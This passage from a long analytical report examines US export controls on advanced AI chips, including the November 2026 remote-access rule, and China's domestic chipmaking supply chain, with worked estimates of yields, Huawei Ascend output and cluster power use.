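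In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to its export controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US jurisdiction to more machines made abroad. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the package exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls. The package also added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, and created an exception that lets suppliers send some equipment to particular restricted factories.

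Most tools for mature nodes can still go to Chinese factories that are not on the list. This is a problem for BIS because some of the same machines can also make advanced chips. A DUV machine bought for 28-nanometre production, for example, can print finer patterns with repeated exposures. *Where the Chips Fall* gives the best-known example of how far a Chinese factory could get, the 7-nanometre processor that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, made for a phone Huawei released in September 2023. That was well past the 14-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce.

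Controls on design software are narrower. In August 2022 BIS restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers use at the most advanced nodes. Chinese designers can generally still license American tools for older types of transistor, unless they are on the Entity List, as Huawei is. But the US can restrict this access at short notice. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers that they needed licences to sell design software to China, then withdrew the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. The episode gave Chinese planners a good reason to develop domestic software even while American software was available.

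### Foreign factories that make chips for Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip may try to design its own and have it made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blocked this route for Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it extended the restriction to all Chinese customers for chips that exceeded its performance thresholds.

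These controls are hard to enforce because a chip manufacturer knows the circuit design and the customer's name, but not necessarily who will end up using the chip. In October 2024, the analysis company TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

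In January 2025 BIS put the burden of proof on manufacturers. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that a processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The factory can overcome this presumption if the designer has BIS approval, or counts as authorised because it is from Taiwan or certain allied countries. It can also do so if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor might have 20 billion, while an H200 has 80 billion. The authorised status was due to become harder to keep after 13 April 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed that date shortly beforehand.

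In November 2026, BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed some of these options for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips. A Chinese company designing an ordinary phone or car processor at an advanced node now has fewer ways to show that the chip is harmless. It can still use older nodes, and it can use advanced ones if the factory overcomes the presumption or gets a licence.

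### Chinese companies' own data centres abroad

Until November 2023, a Chinese company could avoid the chip controls by buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. A rule that took effect that month closed this route. It requires a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China.

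In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and absorbed the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the new rule, which left some doubt about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that it does, wherever the subsidiary is (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

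The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until BIS said otherwise, but it did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

These rules are stricter for purchases abroad than for purchases in China. The January 2026 policy offers case-by-case review only for H200s going from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Alibaba wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. This fits badly with the aim of keeping computing power out of China, although BIS may find it easier to impose conditions on direct exports than on chips moving between other countries.

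### Renting chips abroad

Companies that could not buy chips could still rent computing time on them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore send its data to a foreign data centre, train a model on Nvidia's latest chips and download it without anyone exporting a chip to China.

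TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed International filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

Diversion, in which someone buys chips for a permitted destination and secretly sends them on to China, is distinct from renting and was already illegal. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips as well as renting them out.

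Congress had also been working on the rental gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule instead relies on BIS's existing power over the movement and use of chips.

Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

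The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. A developer with 758 H200s could train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier in about three months at full speed, or perhaps six to nine months in practice. That is enough computing power to train modest models and run a good deal of inference, but it falls short of the clusters of 10,000 chips or more that Chinese companies would want for their largest models.

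To prevent companies from avoiding the threshold by spreading a contract over several sites, BIS counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to share work as one system. Separate sites that each stay below the threshold could still serve Chinese customers, but they would be hard to use for one large training run.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable", understandably, since BIS had told the industry for years that its regulations did not cover remote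 access.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media, are exempt. ByteDance could presumably keep using American chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but would need to keep that work separate from training language models. Data centres inside the United States also still appear to be available, since a chip that stays in the country is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology says the Remote Access Security Act was meant to cover this kind of access.

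The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so Microsoft could bring chips to a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a local competitor would need it. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

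*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the BIS press release, attributes the text of the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that the authorship was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule. It is therefore unclear how strictly Commerce will apply it, and the text could change after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

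The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to run computing facilities in emerging markets, which the communications sector plan encourages them to do, because several of the most likely locations are now on the list of five. A Chinese operator there would need a US licence for Nvidia chips or have to install Chinese ones, which are already scarce in China. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

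## Manufacturing AI chips in China: the steps, capacity and bottlenecks

As the United States tightens limits on buying or renting foreign chips, Chinese AI companies depend more on domestically made processors. China has companies at every step of chip production, but some are much closer to their foreign rivals than others. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview from a research institute in Bratislava, puts China's processor fabrication three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, three to four years behind the leading memory makers. As of late 2026, the hardest steps are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography.

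| Step | Leading Chinese companies | Foreign suppliers they would replace | Gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head (Alibaba), Kunlunxin (Baidu) | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 |
| Design software | Empyrean | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Chinese tools exist but perform less well |
| Processor fabrication | SMIC | TSMC | About half the transistor density |
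| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 20–30% of output usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix |
| Packaging | JCET, SJ Semiconductor | TSMC, ASE | About half as much processor silicon per package |
| Lithography machines | Aishengna, SMEE, Yuliangsheng | ASML | First immersion DUV machines under test; EUV at prototype stage |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Nata | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Under 1% of the market for immersion DUV |

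### Design and design software

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. CEIAS places Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin behind it, followed by several startups that ship modest numbers. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited production of 7-nanometre-class chips is a more immediate constraint than design ability.

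Engineers need software to design a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The software simulates the circuit, places the transistors, routes the wires between them and checks the layout against the factory's rules. Those rules differ for every manufacturing process, so a software supplier has to work closely with the factory while the process is still new. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have done this with TSMC for decades. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, is strongest in analog circuits and display panels, which are simpler than an AI processor. Huawei lost normal access to American tools in 2019 and said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed replacements for chips at 14 nanometres and above.

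Zhang Xiaorong, the analyst quoted by Global Times, says the industry's main weak points include design software, lithography machines and high-end materials. He says that in many other segments, Chinese products exist but lag behind foreign ones.

### How a DUV machine can make a 7-nanometre chip

The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

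line width = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and chipmakers struggle to push it below about 0.28. At that value, an immersion DUV machine with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 can print lines 40 nanometres wide. With gaps of equal width between them, the lines repeat every 80 nanometres.

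That is too coarse for the densest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip, which has a line about every 40 nanometres, or in a 5-nanometre-class chip, which has one about every 30. An EUV machine with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33 can print either spacing in a single exposure, even at an easier k₁ of 0.35.

A factory with only DUV machines has two ways around the limit. It can split the pattern between two masks, print every second line, etch those lines into the layer below, then recoat the wafer and print the lines in between. Or it can print lines 80 nanometres apart, deposit a thin film on both sides of each one and remove the original line, which leaves two lines of film in its place. Doubling the lines again gives one every 20 nanometres, fine enough for a 5-nanometre-class chip. The second method produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them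 into a circuit.

A layer that needs one EUV exposure may need three or four DUV exposures, with etching and deposition between them, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Each extra step can also ruin a chip. For example, if the second exposure prints its lines a few nanometres out of place, neighbouring wires can touch.

The losses multiply with each exposure. Suppose a chip has ten dense layers and each exposure, with the steps around it, spoils 1% of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 90% of the chips survive, compared with only 74% with three. Real losses vary from step to step, but they build up in the same way.

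TSMC showed that the method works commercially when it began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone. It switched to EUV for the densest layers of its 5-nanometre process in 2020. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* treats 7 nanometres as the practical limit without EUV. The research group Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach the equivalent of 5 nanometres without EUV but go no further this decade, because each additional exposure slows production and raises costs.

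### SMIC's processes in late 2026

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. Epoch AI puts it in the 7-nanometre class, though press reports often describe it as a 5-nanometre process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026), which reports on a teardown of the Huawei phone processor that uses N+3, also puts the process in the 7-nanometre class. The teardown found that SMIC had packed transistors more closely than before, but that the chip was still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals. Efficiency matters even more in a data centre, where operators pay for both electricity and cooling.

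Transistor density is a better guide to a process than its name. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one the year after, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's through 2030.

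SMIC does not publish its yields or capacity at these nodes, and its revenue is a poor guide to them. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of sales in China. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited strong demand for AI-related chips, but his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These go into servers alongside AI processors, and factories generally make them at mature nodes.

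### A worked example: Ascend chips per wafer

A die is one rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. The number of dies on a wafer is roughly

π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, by Epoch AI's estimate. For a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies, enough for 71 chips if every die works. The table shows the results at lower yields, assuming no losses in packaging. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make about 1.07 million chips of the 950 series in 2026.

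| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers for 1.07 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 14 | 75,000 |
| 40% | 57 | 29 | 37,000 |
| 60% | 86 | 43 | 25,000 |
| 80% | 114 | 57 | 19,000 |

Raising the yield from 20% to 40% doubles the output of working chips, as building a second factory of the same size would, but requires no more lithography machines.

Yield also explains why Huawei moved to a smaller die. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. If a factory gets a 40% yield on the larger die, about the level that press reports suggested for Huawei's AI chips in early 2025, it has roughly 0.14 defects per square centimetre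 and would get a yield of about 58% on the smaller die.

A wafer holds 80 of the larger dies, so at a 40% yield it supplies 32 good ones, enough for 16 chips with two dies each. With the smaller die, it supplies 82 good ones, enough for 41 chips, and the total area of working silicon per wafer rises by about half. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC.

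At a 40% yield, Huawei's 950 series would use about 3,100 wafers a month, which is a small number in an industry where a large factory processes tens of thousands. But Huawei's phone processors need the same production lines, and Liang and Li count 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for SMIC's capacity. A smaller company that can't get wafers won't run short of memory, which may be why Liang and Li see fabrication as the main constraint, while Epoch AI, which studies only Huawei, says it is memory.

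### High-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer drills tiny vertical channels through memory dies, fills them with metal and bonds eight or twelve dies into a stack. One bad die or joint can spoil the whole stack. HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data connections per stack. Under the industry standard, a stack can transfer up to about 1,230 gigabytes a second and hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

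CXMT had started trial production of HBM3E by September 2026, and T-Head and Cambricon were testing it for products that could go on sale in 2027. At the end of October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units to produce the same number of good ones. Its product is expected to cost more.

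The figures come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and CXMT did not comment. One said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Samsung and its rivals already sell HBM4, so CXMT is one generation behind by product name but closer to two by performance, which helps explain why accounts of the gap differ.

A company would not normally start production at such a low yield, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chip designers can't get enough HBM to raise their own output. Some buy it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the usual price. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

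CXMT also gives up sales of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, with every wafer it moves to HBM at a 25% yield. It is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and a worldwide shortage has driven up the price. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The company says that yields are improving at its three factories, but this refers to all its production, not HBM specifically.

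Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950DT uses HBM, which it reads at 4,000 gigabytes a second. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper type, similar to the memory in phones, and reads it at 1,600 gigabytes a second. Running the 70-billion-parameter model from the factory example for a single user, the 950DT would generate about 57 tokens a second and the 950PR about 23.

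Huawei designed the slower chip, the 950PR, for the stage in which a model processes the question. The model can process all 2,000 tokens of the engineer's question in one pass, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the chips that generate the answer. CXMT can supply the cheaper memory in quantity, and in September it announced mass production of two new higher-capacity memory chips of the type used in phones, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*.

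### Packaging

TSMC leads in packaging AI chips. In China, JCET is the largest packaging company, and SJ Semiconductor specialises in the dense packaging that AI chips need. The processor and memory are linked through a shared base called an interposer. Its wires are far coarser than those in a processor, so a factory can make it at a mature node with older DUV machines. Packaging is therefore one of the more promising ways for China to compensate for weaker fabrication.

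Huawei intends to double performance with each of its next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970 of 2028 four times as fast as the 950. The N+4 process can provide only about a fifth more density, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. In September, Huawei said the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3, so the new date depends on memory and packaging rather than on a better process from SMIC.

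Bigger packages are also riskier, because a fault in one joint late in the process can waste two or more good processor dies and several stacks of HBM, the parts that China finds hardest to replace. TSMC is also making its packages bigger. Its largest in 2026 have 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028.

In the longer term, Huawei intends to use LogicFolding, its version of the three-dimensional stacking that the Plan supports. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processor dies in 2028, using a much denser manufacturing process than Huawei's.

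### Lithography machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on machines from ASML, which has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV lithography. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count, and still buys the less advanced models. ASML earned about 16% of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026. The machines already in Chinese factories need spare parts and regular maintenance, so foreign governments can also apply pressure by restricting servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April, would ban servicing at SMIC, CXMT and several other companies, which Tom's Hardware says would directly affect the machines that produce China's advanced chips.

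A domestic alternative appeared in July 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders founded it in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. It has absorbed teams from China's two main developers of lithography machines, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, which is affiliated with a Huawei-backed equipment maker.

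"Mass production" overstates the plan, which was for about five DUV lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that chipmakers were beginning to test them for 28-nanometre production. Analysts at JP Morgan said that making a handful was very different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

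Even a modest domestic machine would be useful, because only some of the layers in a 7-nanometre chip need the finest printing. If Aishengna's machines can handle the easier layers, SMIC can keep its ASML machines for the rest. The domestic machines would also keep production of mature chips going if the Netherlands stopped sales or servicing altogether.

AI Futures Project used two methods to estimate how long the harder milestones will take. In the first, it judged China's best machine in 2025, Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre prototype, to be close to ASML's machines of 2007, and counted how long the next steps took from there. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7-nanometre work in 2015, eight years after 2007, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production with such machines in 2018, 11 years after 2007. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The second method adds the time that the global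 industry needed to the date when China's own efforts began.

| Milestone, in large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From comparable ASML machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

AI Futures Project published the forecast in June, before the news about Aishengna, but the news fits it fairly well. ASML shipped the first model of its main immersion line in 2009, two years after the machines that AI Futures Project used for comparison.

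The method's obvious weakness is that it rests on one company's history. ASML had to discover what worked, whereas Chinese engineers already know this, can take apart imported machines and have hired former ASML staff. AI could also speed up software and simulation, though AI Futures Project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. However, ASML had excellent suppliers and eager customers, while Chinese chipmakers have bought almost none of SMEE's older machines because an ASML machine produces more good chips per hour.

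Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. He predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The two EUV forecasts may be compatible, since ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019.

China's EUV work is at an early stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed project had built a prototype, reportedly with parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. Earlier reports that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026 were never confirmed. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese components. Its power was 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's light sources ran at about 250 watts when chipmakers first used its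 EUV machines for volume production, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews two South Korean professors who suggest other reasons for such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract more money.

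### Other equipment and materials

Chinese companies have done better with other kinds of machine. Naura and AMEC sell equipment for etching patterns into a wafer and depositing thin films on it, and compete with Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Naura's and AMEC's sales have grown quickly since the export controls tightened. Their machines are particularly useful to SMIC because multiple exposure requires so much extra etching and deposition. Foreign suppliers remain stronger in the machines that measure wafers and find defects, which a factory needs to raise its yield.

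A shortage of materials could stop production just as a shortage of machines could. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for lithography, comes mostly from Japan. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion DUV uses. Even a fully Chinese lithography machine would still depend on Japan for the coating. Photoresist spoils within months, so China cannot build up a stock for several years as it did with HBM.

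New suppliers of machines and chemicals also need customers to improve, but a chipmaker risks a batch of valuable wafers each time it tests their products. The National People's Congress text of the Plan promises to improve support for the first users of new equipment, materials and software. It also lists chipmaking equipment, ultra-pure metals and high-purity quartz among the machinery and materials for companies to develop and bring into production.

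The industry's leaders put forward proposals in a paper shortly before the legislature met in March 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls the paper important and says it reflected the Plan's approach, which he describes as strengthening all the industries around computing instead of concentrating on catching up at one process node. Aishengna's absorption of rival teams suggests that the state is also willing to reorganise companies it considers too scattered.

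Schaefer is more doubtful about what government can achieve. She argues that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. That seems right for the physics of an EUV light source, but the state can press SMIC to test Chinese machines on real wafers. AI Futures Project considers such pressure decisive for whether chipmakers adopt the machines.

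### How many AI chips China produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is the median estimate from a model that adds up the chips Huawei could complete with memory from each source. Half of that figure comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in total.

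The 2025 figure overstates what Chinese factories could produce. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large quantities of both, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that the stock runs out in 2026. The table breaks down the 2026 estimate by the origin of the parts. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures, using a total processing performance of 8,000 for the 950, about half that of an H100, and a total for all versions equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

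| Chip | Units in 2026 | Main source of processor dies | Source of memory | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Chinese, slower than HBM | 379,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | TSMC stockpile and SMIC | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 339,000 |

About two-thirds of these chips, with 57% of the computing power, have Chinese memory, but only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. That number could be too high, because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter and CXMT's HBM3E was just entering limited production. Huawei would have to use older HBM from CXMT or supplies from XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan. Once the foreign stock is gone, Huawei will need much more domestic HBM just to replace the 910Cs.

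Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei. For the industry as a whole, the Taiwanese research company TrendForce projected that domestic chips would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, up from about 10% in 2023. Agent Scout (2026), which takes the figure from a CSIS report, presents it as a sign that the export controls sped up China's move to domestic chips.

Chinese companies' market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because it rises when Nvidia sells less in China, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. A 910C with a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory also counts as domestic because Huawei designed it. A stricter measure would count only chips with processors and memory from Chinese factories, and the strictest would also require Chinese machines and materials. No Ascend chip in volume production would qualify under the strictest measure, since SMIC prints them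 all on ASML machines.

### Growth in mature chips and memory

The chip industry as a whole looks much healthier than this. Its sales rose 20.2% to 1.73 trillion yuan in 2025, and exports rose 26.8% to $201.9 billion. Exports reached $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost double the total for the same period a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026).

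Most of this comes from mature chips and ordinary memory. These don't need EUV machines, and China has the factories, customers and engineers to make them cheaply. Higher prices also account for a large part of the recent jump, so a doubling in the value of exports doesn't mean that China shipped twice as many chips. CXMT, for example, attributes its growth to higher DRAM prices as well as greater capacity. The export totals also include chips from foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

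AI processors are still a small business by comparison. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for about $20,000. If every Ascend chip sold for that much, Huawei's entire 2026 output would be worth $30 billion, less than CXMT would earn in six months at its latest quarterly rate.

Success in mature chips indirectly helps China make advanced ones by bringing in money, training engineers and giving Chinese equipment makers customers whose requirements they can already meet. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst who spoke to Global Times, takes the sales and export figures as evidence that China should be able to solve its semiconductor choke points by the end of 2030. For lithography, that would be two years before AI Futures Project's earliest date for 7-nanometre DUV production and seven years before its earliest date for EUV.

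## Combining domestic chips into large clusters, and the software they need

Huawei's main response to the export controls is to link more chips together to make up for their slower speed. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025), told customers that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would build bigger systems from the chips it could get.

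The CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced that year, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as one Nvidia chip, but Huawei uses five times as many, so its system is almost twice as fast and reads memory 2.1 times as quickly. Customers had more than 1,000 systems of this generation by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

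### What each extra chip adds

One Ascend 950DT takes 17.5 milliseconds per token to read the 70-gigabyte model from the factory example. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the model, they can read their shares at the same time in 2.2 milliseconds. But each chip then has only part of every intermediate result, so the chips have to exchange results, typically twice in each of the model's roughly 80 layers. Xu puts the network delay in Huawei's newest design at 2.1 microseconds, so 160 exchanges add about a third of a millisecond per token.

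| Chips sharing the model | Reading memory, ms per token | Exchanging results, ms per token | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 0 | 57 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.34 | about 400 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.34 | about 1,640 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.34 | about 2,830 |

Increasing the number of chips from 64 to 1,024 less than doubles the speed. Real exchanges also take longer than assumed here, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. An operator would normally split the model across a few chips and use the rest to serve other customers.

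Large systems are more useful for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and read. The messages between chips are also tiny, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's slower links matter less for these models.

### The Atlas 950 and an Nvidia rack

Huawei's current system is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Xu announced it in September 2025 with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, but Huawei's product specifications only go up to 1,024 chips. The system shown at a conference in Jinan in October 2026 also had 1,024 chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). The specifications list 96 gigabytes of memory per chip, down from the 144 that Xu announced, which is consistent with the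 HBM shortage.

The table compares 16 of Huawei's 64-chip cabinets with one GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 B300 chips. One petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS. The Nvidia speed and memory figures are 72 times those of a single B300, and the power figure is a typical one for the rack.

| | Huawei Atlas 950 | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| First in use | 2026 | 2025 |
| Cabinets | 16 | 1 |
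| Chips | 1,024 | 72 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, petaFLOPS | 498 | 162 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4,096 | 576 |
| Power, kilowatts | about 1,600 | about 140 |
| Kilowatts per petaFLOPS | 3.2 | 0.9 |

Three Nvidia racks would match the Huawei system's computing speed using about 420 kilowatts instead of 1,600, so the Huawei system needs nearly four times as much electricity for the same computation. Huawei's figure also excludes the separate cabinets for network equipment. The 2025 design had one network cabinet for every four chip cabinets.

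The gap is much smaller for memory bandwidth, where Huawei needs about 1.6 times as much electricity for the same bandwidth. Its disadvantage is therefore smaller in generating answers, which depends mostly on memory, than in training.

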